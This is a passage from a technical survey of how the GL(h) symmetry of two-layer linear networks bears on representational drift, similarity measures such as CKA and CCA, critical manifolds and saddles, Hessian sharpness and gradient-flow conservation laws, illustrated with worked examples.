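Neuroscientists have observed something similar in animals, where the activity that a stimulus evokes in a group of neurons changes over time while behaviour remains stable. They call this representational drift. Braun and colleagues conclude that drift need not indicate any change in function. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, propose a mechanism for it. A two-layer linear network that keeps learning from single examples receives a slightly random gradient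 at every step. The paper separates the resulting motion into fluctuations away from the surface of minimum loss, which the gradient keeps within a limited range, and motion along the surface, which nothing opposes. The weights therefore diffuse along the surface like a particle in a liquid.

Their calculation predicts that the representation of a stimulus drifts more slowly if the stimulus appears more often, which agrees with experiments on the piriform cortex, a brain area that processes smells. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) extends the analysis to supervised networks whose hidden layer is at least as wide as the input and the output. It separates out a smaller network that handles the task-relevant part of the data. In suitable coordinates, this network's two layers are transposes of each other, and the data determine them up to a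 rotation of the hidden layer. The task-relevant part of the representation can therefore drift only by rotating.

### Every similarity measure chooses a group

Any method for comparing two hidden layers must specify which differences to ignore. *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (2022) describes a family of measures that take the distance between two representations after aligning them as well as possible, where the permitted alignments must form a group. The paper's two standard examples are permutations, which only reorder the units, and rotations. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), which develops this family, requires the alignments to preserve lengths. GL(h) does not meet that requirement unless one first rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance.

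Three measures illustrate the choice:

- Unit matching pairs each unit of one network with a unit of the other so that the sum of the correlations is as large as possible. With absolute correlations, it is unaffected by reordering, rescaling or flipping the sign of units, but not by mixing them.
- Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the combination of units in one network and the combination in the other that correlate most strongly. It then looks for further pairs, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. It is unaffected by all of GL(h).
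- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts the average activity from each hidden layer, computes the two similarity matrices and measures how well they agree. It is unaffected by O(h) and by a common rescaling of all units.

Applied to the running example with inputs of mean zero, they give the following scores for the similarity between the reference solution and other points of its orbit:

| Compared with the reference solution | Unit matching | CKA | CCA |
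|---|---|---|---|
| 45-degree rotation | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shear with c = 1 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Shear with c = 10 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Unit matching ranks the mild shear as closer to the reference than the rotation, and CKA ranks them the other way around. All four networks compute diag(3, 1), so only CCA's scores meet the criterion.

CCA nevertheless has a serious weakness. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves that if a hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples, every measure that is invariant under GL(h) gives the same score to all full-rank representations. This is because some invertible map turns any one of these representations into any other. The elephant task has 16 items and 16 units, so the theorem applies and CCA cannot distinguish an elephant from a hierarchy there.

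Kornblith and colleagues also argue that a measure should treat stretching the hidden layer differently from rotating it, because gradient descent is sensitive to stretching but not to rotation. Networks trained from different random starts also tend to agree in the directions along which their activity varies most, and CCA gives these no more weight than any other direction. Linear CKA is closely related to CCA but weights each direction by its variance. A measure that is unaffected by rotations and by the rescaling of individual units must also be unaffected by all of GL(h), because every invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, followed by a rescaling of each axis, followed by another rotation or reflection.

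One test of these measures used ten convolutional networks, each with ten layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The task was to match each layer in one network to the corresponding layer in another. Linear CKA found the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% and 10.6% for two versions of CCA and 45.4% for linear regression. On transformers, whose layers are all equally wide, every measure did reasonably well, and one version of CCA was among the best. The test shows that CKA detects something that training reproduces from one run to the next. It doesn't show that networks with a high CKA compute the same function, or that a low CKA means they don't.

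Later work has been less favourable to CKA, but has not always favoured CCA. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tests whether similarity measures respond to differences that affect what a simple classifier can extract from a layer. On two language tasks, a weighted form of CCA tracked these differences less well than CKA and the Procrustes distance, which first rotates one representation onto the other. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) tests similarity more directly by joining the early layers of one network to the late layers of another and measuring how well the combination works. It finds that a variant of CKA can deviate considerably from this functional similarity, and that CKA's numerical values have no intuitive meaning.

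Sample size is another problem. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that CKA depends on the ratio of features to samples and can be high where there is no similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a corrected version that removes an upward bias from the quantities used to compute CKA. But CKA is a ratio, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) shows that CKA has no unbiased estimator and proposes a related distance that has one.

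More data would reduce these estimation problems, but another objection concerns the choice of O(h) itself. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, consider four ReLU units that respond to directions on a circle, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Turning all four preferred directions by an angle φ doesn't affect how well a linear readout can recover the stimulus, but it does change the similarity matrix. The dot product between the hidden vectors for two stimuli 90 degrees apart is sin φ cos φ, which varies between 0 and ½. They prove that the full similarity matrices of two such codes agree only if a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer relates the codes, which is often not the case for nonlinear codes. They also show that training noise can make the similarity matrix drift. Similarities between inputs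 are therefore safer to study than single units in a linear network at minimum norm, but not necessarily in other networks.

### But the units of a trained network are real

A trained network is a single point on an orbit, with particular numbers in W1 and W2, and anyone can set some of them to zero and observe the result. If deleting unit 1 raises the loss to 6, that is a fact about this network, even though the same deletion would raise the loss to 2 in other networks on the orbit.

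This reply is correct, and it defends every claim about how a particular intervention would affect this particular network. An engineer who wants to remove a unit without retraining needs to know the deletion loss. On unreliable hardware, the reference solution is preferable to the sheared one because noise in the weights harms it less. Two networks that compute the same function can respond differently to damage, and these differences depend on the weights.

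Even if deleting a unit removes an ability, it doesn't follow that the network computes the ability in that unit. In the sheared network, the loss is higher without unit 1 than without both units, so the deletion loss of 6 cannot be unit 1's contribution. The result also doesn't transfer to another network with the same function, or to the same network after it has drifted along the fibre. Retraining both layers after the deletion removes the difference between the units too, because the lowest loss the remaining unit can reach is 0.5, whichever unit was deleted and wherever the network was on the orbit.

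Unit-level findings would transfer if training always ended at the same point of the orbit, or at least lined up the units with the modes. Braun and colleagues deliberately leave open which solution training reaches, and their elephant examples show only what solutions are possible. Whether gradient descent tends to align units with certain axes is a separate question about its dynamics and the starting weights.

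Nonlinear units can also avoid this problem. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) consider two networks related exactly by affine maps at two adjacent layers. They prove that if the task makes real use of every ReLU or softplus unit in the earlier layer, the two networks' units in that layer must match one to one, up to rescaling. The proof relies on the kink or curvature that each unit adds to the function, so it does not apply to a linear layer.

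## Why do critical points come in manifolds?

Inserting G and its inverse between the layers leaves M unchanged, so the error E = T − M doesn't change either. The two gradients, −W2^T E and −E W1^T, do change, because each contains one of the layers. At the new weights they are

gradient for W1: −(W2 G^-1)^T E = G^-T (−W2^T E)

gradient for W2: −E (G W1)^T = (−E W1^T) G^T

where G^-T is the transpose of G^-1. Each new gradient is the old one times an invertible matrix, so it vanishes exactly when the old one does. If one point of an orbit is critical, then the whole orbit is. Orbits are smooth surfaces, or manifolds, and most of them have positive dimension, so a critical point usually has others arbitrarily close to it.

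Away from critical points, the length of the gradient varies along an orbit. A training program that stops when the gradient is short may therefore stop at one network and continue at another that computes the same function.

The Hessian follows a similar rule. Write all the weights as one long vector θ. The action of G on θ is linear, so some invertible matrix F takes θ to Fθ, and L(Fθ) = L(θ) for every θ. A small step v away from θ corresponds to the step Fv away from Fθ, and both steps change the loss by the same amount. Comparing the second-order terms gives

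H(θ) = F^T H(Fθ) F

Matrices related in this way are called congruent. By Sylvester's law of inertia, congruent matrices have the same numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues. The sizes of the eigenvalues can differ unless G is a rotation or reflection, because F then preserves lengths. Wendin and Altafini give the corresponding rule for linear networks of any depth and use it to show that a change of hidden basis never changes the nature of a critical point.

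The gradient stays at zero as the weights move along a critical orbit, so the loss has no curvature in those directions. The Hessian therefore has at least as many zero eigenvalues as the orbit has dimensions.

### One Hessian by hand

Take the second plateau of the learning curve, W1 = W2 = diag(√3, 0), where E = diag(0, 1). Add a small matrix A to W1 and a small matrix B to W2. The product changes by W2 A + B W1 + B A, so up to second order the loss changes by

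½ ‖W2 A + B W1‖² − (sum of the entries of E times those of B A)

The first-order terms are missing because the point is critical. Substituting the weights gives

(3/2)(a11 + b11)² + (3/2) a12² + (3/2) b21² − a12 b21 − a22 b22

The eight variables separate into small groups, and each group gives its eigenvalues directly:

- a11 and b11 give 6 and 0. The zero belongs to a11 = −b11, which makes unit 1's input weight larger and its output weight smaller.
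- a12 and b21 give 4 and 2.
- a22 and b22 give 1 and −1. The loss falls if they grow with the same sign, so that unit 2 begins to carry the second mode.
- a21 and b12 don't appear, so they give two more zeros. Unit 2 can read the first input as long as it has no output weights, or write to the first output as long as it has no input weights.

The eigenvalues are 6, 4, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 and −1. The three zeros match the dimension of the orbit, which is 3.

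### Which functions can be critical?

Suppose that the inputs are whitened and that the target is T = diag(s1, …, sk), with k different positive strengths. The hidden layer can have any width h. At a critical point, W2^T E = 0 and E W1^T = 0. Multiplying the first equation by W1^T from the left and the second by W2^T from the right gives M^T E = 0 and E M^T = 0, or

M^T T = M^T M,  T M^T = M M^T

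The right-hand sides are symmetric, so the left-hand sides are too, which means that M^T T = T M and T M^T = M T. Then

T² M = T (M^T T) = (T M^T) T = M T²

The (i, j) entry of this equation is si² Mij = sj² Mij. The strengths are all different, so every off-diagonal entry of M is zero. On the diagonal, M^T T = M^T M becomes si Mii = Mii², so each Mii is either 0 or si.

A critical function therefore reproduces a set I of the target's modes exactly and omits the rest. The number of modes in I, r, is the rank of M, so it can't exceed h. The loss is half the sum of the squared strengths of the omitted modes. Different sets usually have different losses, but they can have the same one. With strengths 3, 4 and 5, for example, the loss is 12.5 whether the function omits the strongest mode or the other two.

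For a given I, the critical points form exactly one orbit of the GL symmetry. The entries of E are zero except at the missing modes, so W2^T E = 0 means that all weights from the hidden units to the output of a missing mode are zero, and E W1^T = 0 means that all weights from its input to the hidden units are zero. This fixes the image of W2 and the kernel of W1, which together with M determine the orbit. Both layers have rank r, so the orbit has dimension h² − (h − r)² = 2hr − r².

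This is the whitened case of the classification that Baldi and Hornik published in 1989. If h is at least k, every subset of the modes is possible, so there are 2^k critical orbits.

### Counting the ways down

The Hessian has the same number of negative eigenvalues at every point of an orbit, by Sylvester's law, so we need to count them at only one. We choose the point where each kept mode has its own unit, with input and output weights equal to the square root of the mode's strength, and the other h − r units have all their weights set to zero. The Hessian then separates into small blocks again, and negative eigenvalues can come from only two sources.

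A spare unit can start to carry a missing mode of strength s. If a is its weight from that mode's input and b is its weight to that mode's output, the loss changes by −s ab, whose Hessian has eigenvalues s and −s. There are h − r spare units and k − r missing modes, so there are (h − r)(k − r) such pairs of eigenvalues.

A unit that already carries a mode of strength c can also turn towards a missing mode of strength s. The loss then changes by ½c(a² + b²) − s ab, with eigenvalues c + s and c − s. The second of these is negative if the missing mode is stronger than the kept one. Hence

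number of negative directions = (h − r)(k − r) + number of pairs in which a missing mode is stronger than a kept one

For the example at width 2, this gives four critical orbits. The last column lists the eigenvalues at the point where both layers equal the square root of M.

| Modes kept | Loss | Dimension | Negative directions | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3, 3, 1, 1, −1, −1, −3, −3 |
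| only the mode of strength 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 6, 4, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1 |
| only the mode of strength 1 | 4.5 | 3 | 2 | 4, 3, 2, 0, 0, 0, −2, −3 |
| both | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6, 4, 4, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In every row, the number of zeros equals the dimension. This also holds at any width under these assumptions, so the loss curves up or down in every direction that leaves the orbit.

Each additional hidden unit adds one direction of negative curvature for every missing mode. At width 1, diag(3, 0) is the best function the network can compute, and the weights that compute it are global minima. At width 2, the critical points that compute the same function have one such direction, and at width 3 they have two.

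Trager and colleagues compute the number of negative directions when the rank of M equals the width, so there are no spare units and only the pairs remain. They work at a different point of the orbit, where each unit's output weights have length one and its input weights have length equal to the mode's strength. With the factor ½ used here in the loss, a kept mode of strength 3 and a missing one of strength 1 give eigenvalues of about 9.12 and 0.88 at that point, instead of 4 and 2, but the signs are the same.

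Turning a unit towards a stronger mode can lower the loss. Suppose a network of width 1 carries only the mode of strength 1. If we rotate the unit's input and output directions together, from the second axis towards the first, and choose the strength that best fits the target at each angle, the loss falls throughout the rotation. It starts at 4.5, reaches 3 at 45 degrees, and ends at 0.5 at 90 degrees, where the unit carries the mode of strength 3.

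Wendin and Altafini consider paths along which the network adds missing modes to the ones it already has, and find 2^(k − r) − 1 "unstable submanifolds", one for each nonempty set of missing modes. This count is different from the number of negative eigenvalues, though the two are easy to confuse. At the origin of the example, there are three unstable submanifolds, while the Hessian has four negative eigenvalues.

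### Other data and other targets

The assumption of whitened inputs is easy to remove. Let C be the average of x x^T, and assume that it is invertible. Up to a constant, the loss is

½ ‖T C^½ − W2 (W1 C^½)‖²

so it has the same form as before, with T C^½ as the target and W1 C^½ as the first layer. Trager and colleagues use this substitution to reduce any such regression problem to the approximation of one matrix by another of low rank. It acts on the input side of W1 and G acts on the hidden side, so neither affects the other. But the strengths that matter are now those of T C^½. If the second input of the example has mean square 16 instead of 1, the strengths become 3 and 4, and the mode that used to be the weaker one is now the stronger.

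A rectangular target adds more orbits. Suppose there are three inputs and two outputs, and the target ignores the third input. The gradient conditions then require only that W2 map the third column of W1 to zero. In general, if the target has full rank, the critical set for I gains |n − m|(h − r) dimensions, where n and m are the numbers of inputs and outputs. The set then usually contains several orbits, because the rank of one layer can vary, but it is still a single smooth surface with the same number of negative directions at each point as before.

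These extra directions matter for the claim in Wendin and Altafini's survey that no critical point is isolated. The claim is true if there are more inputs than outputs, because even when M = 0, the first layer can have nonzero weights along input directions that the target maps to zero. In two-layer networks with a square target of full rank, the one exception is the origin, which is isolated because the Hessian there has no zero eigenvalue.

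If the target has a mode of strength zero, the critical set may no longer be a manifold. For T = diag(3, 0) at width 2, the perfect solutions are the fibre of diag(3, 0), which consists of one orbit of dimension 3 and two of dimension 4. The spare unit can have a nonzero weight from the second input or to the second output, but not both. The solutions therefore form two four-dimensional surfaces that cross along the three-dimensional orbit. At the crossing, the Hessian has five zero eigenvalues, one more than the dimension of either surface. If both of the spare unit's weights are nonzero, with values a and b, the loss rises by only ½(ab)², a fourth-order term that does not appear in the Hessian.

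Two modes of equal strength cause a milder complication. The singular value decomposition no longer determines the modes uniquely, so the critical functions form continuous families. For example, if T is twice the identity and the network keeps one direction, any direction in the plane can be that direction. The critical set at width 2 then has dimension 4, with three dimensions from the orbit and one from the choice of direction.

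### Pure and spurious critical points

Because the loss is convex in M, none of the saddles in the example would exist if one could adjust M directly.

Trager and colleagues call a critical point pure if the function it computes is a critical point of the loss on the space of functions that the network can represent. Otherwise they call it spurious, since it exists only because of how the weights parametrise the functions. The definition requires the space of functions to be smooth at M, so for networks with a narrow hidden layer, every critical M of rank below h counts as spurious.

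If we move from the origin to any point with W1 = 0 and W2 nonzero, the network still computes the zero function and its loss is still 5. But the gradient for W1 is now −W2^T T, which isn't zero because T is invertible, so the new point isn't critical.

The same happens at the second plateau. If we give unit 2 a small weight ε to the second output and leave its input weights at zero, M remains diag(3, 0), but gradient descent now increases unit 2's weight from the second input. The weights with ε added belong to one of the larger orbits in the fibre, so no G could have produced them from the saddle.

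Trager and colleagues use this to prove, without computing a Hessian, that such points are saddles. Suppose a critical point has noncritical points arbitrarily close to it that compute the same function. If the critical point were a local minimum, no point in some neighbourhood of it would have a lower loss. The noncritical points in that neighbourhood that compute the same function have the same loss, so they would also be local minima and therefore critical, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a local maximum.

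Whether a critical point is pure depends on the network's width, even if the function stays the same. At width 1, the network can represent only matrices of rank at most one, and diag(0, 1) is a pure critical point on that space, so every pair of layers with this product is critical. At width 2, the network can represent all 2 by 2 matrices, and diag(0, 1) is no longer critical among them. Its fibre still contains critical points, but they fill only one of its three orbits, and gradient descent moves on from points in the other two.

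The critical points of a two-layer linear network thus come in manifolds for two related reasons. Every point in the fibre of a pure critical function is critical. Every point in the orbit of a spurious critical point is also critical, but other orbits in the same fibre may contain no critical points.

Changing the parametrisation does not necessarily remove the spurious points. Trager and colleagues examine a network that divides every layer except the last by its norm. It has the same critical functions as the ordinary network, except any that require one of these layers to be zero.

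### When are there no bad local minima?

Under its assumptions, the count above rules out bad local minima, meaning local minima that are not global, for a two-layer network with squared error. If a mode is missing and there is a spare unit, the spare unit provides a direction that lowers the loss. If there is no spare unit, either some missing mode is stronger than some kept one, which gives a direction of negative curvature, or the network keeps the h strongest modes and has reached the lowest loss possible at its width.

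Several theorems extend this result, and they need different assumptions:

| Loss | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Linear, of any depth and width | Every local minimum is global |
| Any smooth convex loss | No hidden layer narrower than both the input and the output | Every local minimum is global |
| Any smooth convex loss | One output | Every critical point is a global minimum or computes the zero function |
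| Any smooth convex loss | Some hidden layer narrower than both the input and the output | Bad local minima can exist |

Kawaguchi proved the first row for deep networks in 2016, extending Baldi and Hornik's theorem, and Laurent and von Brecht proved the second in 2017. The other two rows come from Trager and colleagues. They also show that for a smooth convex loss, a bad local minimum can only be a pure critical point, with M of the highest rank the network can compute. The points where the parametrisation might have added bad minima are all saddles. This explains the second row, because a network without a narrow layer can compute every matrix, and a convex function on the space of all matrices has no bad local minima.

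This explanation fails for a narrow layer because the matrices of bounded rank do not form a convex set. For example, diag(3, 0) and diag(0, 1) both have rank one, but their average has rank two. Squared error still has no bad minima with a narrow layer, but only because of a special fact about low-rank matrix approximation.

A small change to the loss is enough to lose this protection. Take the example at width 1, and multiply the squared errors in the two off-diagonal entries by w:

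½ [ (3 − M11)² + w M12² + w M21² + (1 − M22)² ]

This is still a convex function of M. At M = diag(0, 1), the unit fits the weaker mode. To turn towards the stronger one, it needs a small weight a from the first input and a small weight b to the first output. To second order, these weights change the loss by (w/2)(a² + b²) − 3ab, whose Hessian has eigenvalues w + 3 and w − 3. For ordinary squared error w is 1, so the second eigenvalue is negative and the unit can turn. If w exceeds 3, both eigenvalues are positive, and diag(0, 1) is a local minimum with loss 4.5, although diag(3, 0) has loss 0.5. With a second hidden unit it would no longer be a local minimum, because that unit could start to fit the stronger mode without changing the off-diagonal entries to first order.

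Trager and colleagues found that such traps are common. They approximated random 3 by 3 matrices by matrices of rank one, measuring the distance after a random linear change of all nine entries. This change mixes both the rows and columns of M, whereas an ordinary dataset mixes only the columns. Of 2,000 trials, 1,403 had more than one local minimum, and some had four. With the ordinary distance there is almost always exactly one. They call the experiment rudimentary, and their random changes of coordinates don't represent the losses people use in practice, but it shows that convexity in M is not enough to rule out these traps when the hidden layer is narrow.

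### Saddles in deeper networks

In a two-layer network with squared error, every saddle in the classification is strict, meaning that its Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. For deep networks, the theorems guarantee only that the remaining critical points are saddles, and some of these are not strict.

The smallest example is a chain of three single weights that should multiply to 1, with loss ½(1 − abc)². Near the origin the loss is ½ − abc plus a sixth-order term, so the second derivatives at the origin are all zero. The origin is still a saddle, since the loss falls if all three weights become positive and rises if one becomes negative and the other two positive. The other critical points with loss ½ are those where exactly two weights are zero. At the point (0, 0, c), the Hessian has eigenvalues c, −c and 0, so the saddle is strict. Together with the origin, these points form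 three lines that cross there, so the critical set is not a manifold even for this small network.

In *A Network Perspective on Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Wendin and Altafini (2025) report a criterion by Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz for telling strict saddles from non-strict ones. A saddle that keeps a weaker mode while omitting a stronger one is strict at any depth. A saddle that keeps the r strongest modes may or may not be strict. A sufficient condition for it to be non-strict is that at least three of the weight matrices have rank exactly r. A two-layer network has only two weight matrices, so it can't satisfy this condition.

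Strictness affects how long gradient flow stays near a saddle. If all the weights of a chain start at 0.001 and the target is 1, two weights take about 6.4 units of time to reach ½, since each weight x grows at a rate of about x while it is small. Three weights take about 998 units, since the rate is then only about x².

The survey cites results showing that gradient methods almost surely avoid strict saddles, even when these are not isolated, but notes that the same might not hold for non-strict saddles. Wendin and Altafini also attribute the plateaus in the learning curves of deep linear networks to non-strict saddles. These saddles can make a plateau much longer, but plateaus can also occur near strict saddles. Both plateaus in the running example do, because the weights that have to grow start out very small.

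### How fast can the weights leave a saddle?

Near a strict saddle, a small deviation along the eigenvector of a negative eigenvalue −μ grows like e^(μt) under gradient flow. Every point of a critical orbit has the same number of such directions, but μ varies along the orbit.

At the second plateau, apply the shear G = [1 0; t 1]. The weights become

W1 = [√3 0; t√3 0],  W2 = [√3 0; 0 0]

Unit 2 now receives the first input, but this has no effect because the unit has no output weights. The most negative eigenvalue is −1 at t = 0, about −0.80 at t = 1 and about −0.48 at t = 3.

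This is because unit 2 now responds to the first input. To reduce the loss, it has to develop a nonzero weight to the second output, but that weight also passes along the first input, which shouldn't affect the second output. Unit 1 must develop an output weight that cancels this contribution. The weights can still leave the saddle, but more of them have to move together.

For this family of shears, the eigenvalue approaches (3 − √13)/2, about −0.30, as t grows. Elsewhere on the orbit, it can get arbitrarily close to zero if the weights of both layers grow. For example, the two units can read the first input with weights √103 and 10, and write to the first output with weights √103 and −10. Their contributions, 103 and −100, sum to 3, so the network still computes diag(3, 0), but the negative eigenvalue is about −0.02.

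| Point on the orbit | Most negative eigenvalue | Time for a deviation to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | −1.00 | 13.8 |
| t = 1 | −0.80 | 17.3 |
| t = 3 | −0.48 | 28.9 |
| Two units that nearly cancel | −0.02 | about 700 |

No eigenvalue can lie below −s, where s is the largest missing strength, because in the second-order formula for the loss the squared term can't be negative and the term with E can't be less than −½s(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²). A spare unit whose weights are all zero reaches this limit, so at this saddle escape is as fast as possible when t = 0.

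The length of a plateau therefore depends on where along the saddle manifold the weights pass and how far they are from it, as well as on the function the network computes during the plateau.

### Sharp and flat minima with the same function

The same freedom affects measures of sharpness. People often call a minimum sharp if the Hessian has large eigenvalues there and flat if they are small, and many have suggested that flat minima generalise better. At a perfect solution E is zero, so the second-order change in the loss is just ½‖W2 A + B W1‖². If both layers are square and invertible, each nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian is the sum of a squared singular value of W1 and a squared singular value of W2. At the reference solution, the squared singular values are 3 and 1 in both layers, so the nonzero eigenvalues are 6, 4, 4 and 2.

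Here are the eigenvalues after the shear G = [1 c; 0 1]:

| c | Largest eigenvalue | Smallest nonzero eigenvalue | Sum of all eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 10.8 | 1.16 | 24 |
| 10 | 408 | 0.04 | 816 |

All three networks compute diag(3, 1), so they have the same error on every dataset. One can make the minimum arbitrarily sharp by choosing c, without affecting generalisation. Dinh and others raised this objection in 2017 for ReLU networks, where multiplying one layer by a positive number and dividing the next by the same number is enough.

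The objection refutes the claim that sharpness alone determines how well a network generalises. It may still be true that, among the minima training finds, flatter ones tend to generalise better. That would depend on which points of the orbits training reaches.

If perturbations are made proportional to the weights, sharpness no longer depends on how each unit is scaled, but it still depends on the choice of units. Suppose every weight receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 10% of its own size. The expected loss then rises by about 0.10 at the reference solution, 0.08 after a 45-degree rotation and 0.16 after the shear with c = 1. To leading order, these increases are 0.02 times the sum of the losses from deleting each unit separately, so this measure of sharpness varies with the choice of units in the same way as the deletion losses do.

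Another repair is to take the lowest sharpness anywhere on the orbit, which depends only on the function. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is the sum of the squared largest singular values of the two layers. The product of those singular values is at least 3, the largest singular value of M, so the sum of their squares is at least 6. The reference solution attains this value. But the repaired measure is just twice the largest singular value of M, which can be computed without the weights or the Hessian.

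The number of nonzero eigenvalues is also the same everywhere on the orbit. In the example it is 4, and the learning coefficient λ is half of that, 2. λ determines the Bayesian penalty for model complexity. To leading order, this penalty doesn't depend on the sizes of the eigenvalues, so it doesn't have the problem that Dinh and others identified.

Sharpness in the ordinary sense still matters for training and robustness. Gradient descent with a fixed step size η can settle at a minimum only if the largest Hessian eigenvalue there is at most about 2/η. For η = 0.1 this limit is about 20, so it can stay at the first two solutions in the table but not at the third. Small independent noise of variance σ² in every weight raises the expected loss by ½σ² times the sum of the eigenvalues, which is why the sheared network did worse than the reference solution in the earlier noise calculation.

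## Does training respect the symmetry, and when does it single out particular units?

If we copy a network and insert G and G^-1 between the copy's layers, both networks compute the same function. If we then train both on the same data, the copy's weights may or may not continue to match the original's weights transformed by G.

Under gradient flow, the original's first layer W1 moves at the rate W2^T E. For the copy's first layer to stay equal to G W1, it would have to move at the rate G W2^T E. But its gradient is the original's multiplied by G^-T, so it moves at the rate G^-T W2^T E. The two rates agree for all weights and errors only if G = G^-T, or G^T G = I, which makes G a rotation or a reflection. The second layer gives the same condition. The loss therefore has the symmetry group GL(h), while gradient flow has only O(h). *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) draws the same distinction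 for networks in which rescaling some of the weights together leaves the loss unchanged but affects the learning dynamics.

Gradient descent moves in the direction of steepest descent, which depends on how we measure the length of a step. Shears and rescalings change lengths in weight space, so they change which direction is steepest.

This affects the function too, because M changes at the rate W2 W2^T E + E W1^T W1. Suppose both layers in the width-2 example start at √ε times the identity for small ε, so that M is ε times the identity and E is close to diag(3, 1). M then initially changes at a rate of about ε [6 0; 0 2]. Applying the shear G = [1 1; 0 1] leaves M the same but changes this rate to about ε [9 2; −2 3]. Both modes therefore grow faster at first in the sheared network, but off-diagonal errors also appear, which never happens in the original.

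Some training methods exploit this. Zhao and colleagues describe "teleportation", which moves the weights along their orbit to a point with a larger gradient before training continues. For example, suppose a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output has the target 3. With weights 1 and 1, the product grows at a rate of 4. With weights 10 and 0.1, the product is also 1 but grows at a rate of about 200. However, gradient descent needs much smaller steps at the second point. Zhao and colleagues also cite work in which gradient descent performed poorly on ReLU networks when units had very unequal input and output weights.

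Other methods are designed to remove the difference. Natural gradient descent measures a step by how much it changes the network's output distribution, so in the limit of small steps it follows the same path through function space from every point of an orbit. With finite steps, the paths differ slightly.

### A quantity that gradient flow cannot change

Let D = W1 W1^T − W2^T W2 be the imbalance between the layers. Under gradient flow, both terms change at the same rate:

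d(W1 W1^T)/dt = W2^T E W1^T + W1 E^T W2 = d(W2^T W2)/dt

D is therefore constant. The same calculation works for any other loss that depends on the weights only through M, with E replaced by minus the gradient of the loss with respect to M, so D stays constant for every dataset.

D is a symmetric h by h matrix, so it contains h(h+1)/2 conserved numbers, or three at width 2 and six at width 3. The i-th diagonal entry is the squared length of unit i's input weights minus the squared length of its output weights. The off-diagonal entry for units i and j is the dot product of their input weights minus the dot product of their output weights.

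Chitour, Liao and Couillet (2018), in *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks*, use the law to show that the weights can't run off to infinity. For two layers, substituting W1 W1^T = W2^T W2 + D gives

M M^T = (W2 W2^T)² + W2 D W2^T

The loss never rises, so M stays bounded. If W2 grew without limit, the first term on the right would outgrow the second, and M would have to grow too. The weights therefore stay bounded, and by a theorem of Łojasiewicz they converge to a single critical point. Chitour and colleagues prove that, for almost all data and one hidden layer at least as wide as the output, almost every initialization leads to a global minimum.

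A further consequence appears if one writes each unit's input weights above its output weights as a single column. Every such column c obeys

dc/dt = [0 E^T; E 0] c

The matrix is the same for every unit, so over any stretch of training, gradient flow multiplies the weights of all units by one common matrix. Any linear relation between units at the start therefore persists. For example, two units that begin as copies remain copies.

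The common matrix has n + m rows, however many units there are, and it preserves the difference between the squared lengths of the input and output parts. Matrices with this property form a set of dimension (n + m)(n + m − 1)/2, which is 6 for the running example. With 100 hidden units, the example has 400 weights, but from a given start they can reach only a six-dimensional surface.

This agrees with the exact count in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023). If the matrix of all these columns has full rank k, the entries of D give k(2h + 1 − k)/2 independent laws. At width 100, k is 4, so D gives 394 independent laws from its 5,050 distinct entries. Marcotte and colleagues also prove that a two-layer linear network has no other independent quantity that gradient flow conserves for every dataset. Whether the same is true of deeper linear networks is still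 open, though their numerical checks found no other conserved quantities.

### Why rotations give no conservation law

Physicists know from Noether's theorem that a continuous symmetry of a mechanical system comes with a conserved quantity. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, prove a counterpart for gradient flow under an additional condition on the symmetry. The connection is easy to see here. For a small number ε, the matrix G = I + εA moves the weights in the direction

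(A W1, −W2 A)

This direction is tangent to the orbit. The loss doesn't change along it, so the gradient is perpendicular to it and gradient flow crosses orbits at right angles.

If A is symmetric, the direction is the gradient of half the trace of AD. The flow moves at right angles to that gradient, so the trace stays constant. This holds for every symmetric A, so every entry of D also stays constant.

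If A is antisymmetric, G is a small rotation and the trace of AD is zero, so the gradient of that trace cannot give the direction of motion. No other function's gradient can either, because repeating the rotation eventually brings the weights back to where they started, and a function whose gradient pointed along the motion would have increased all the way round. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, state the general rule that, for this action, the direction is a gradient exactly when A is symmetric.

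Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, show the limits of the analogy with Noether's theorem using a network the same size as the running example. GL(2) has four independent directions, but there are only three independent conservation laws, and the rotation adds none. They prove that independent conservation laws always yield independent symmetries of the loss, but the converse is false.

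Of the h² dimensions of GL(h), the h(h−1)/2 rotation directions are symmetries of training itself, and the other h(h+1)/2 produce conserved quantities.

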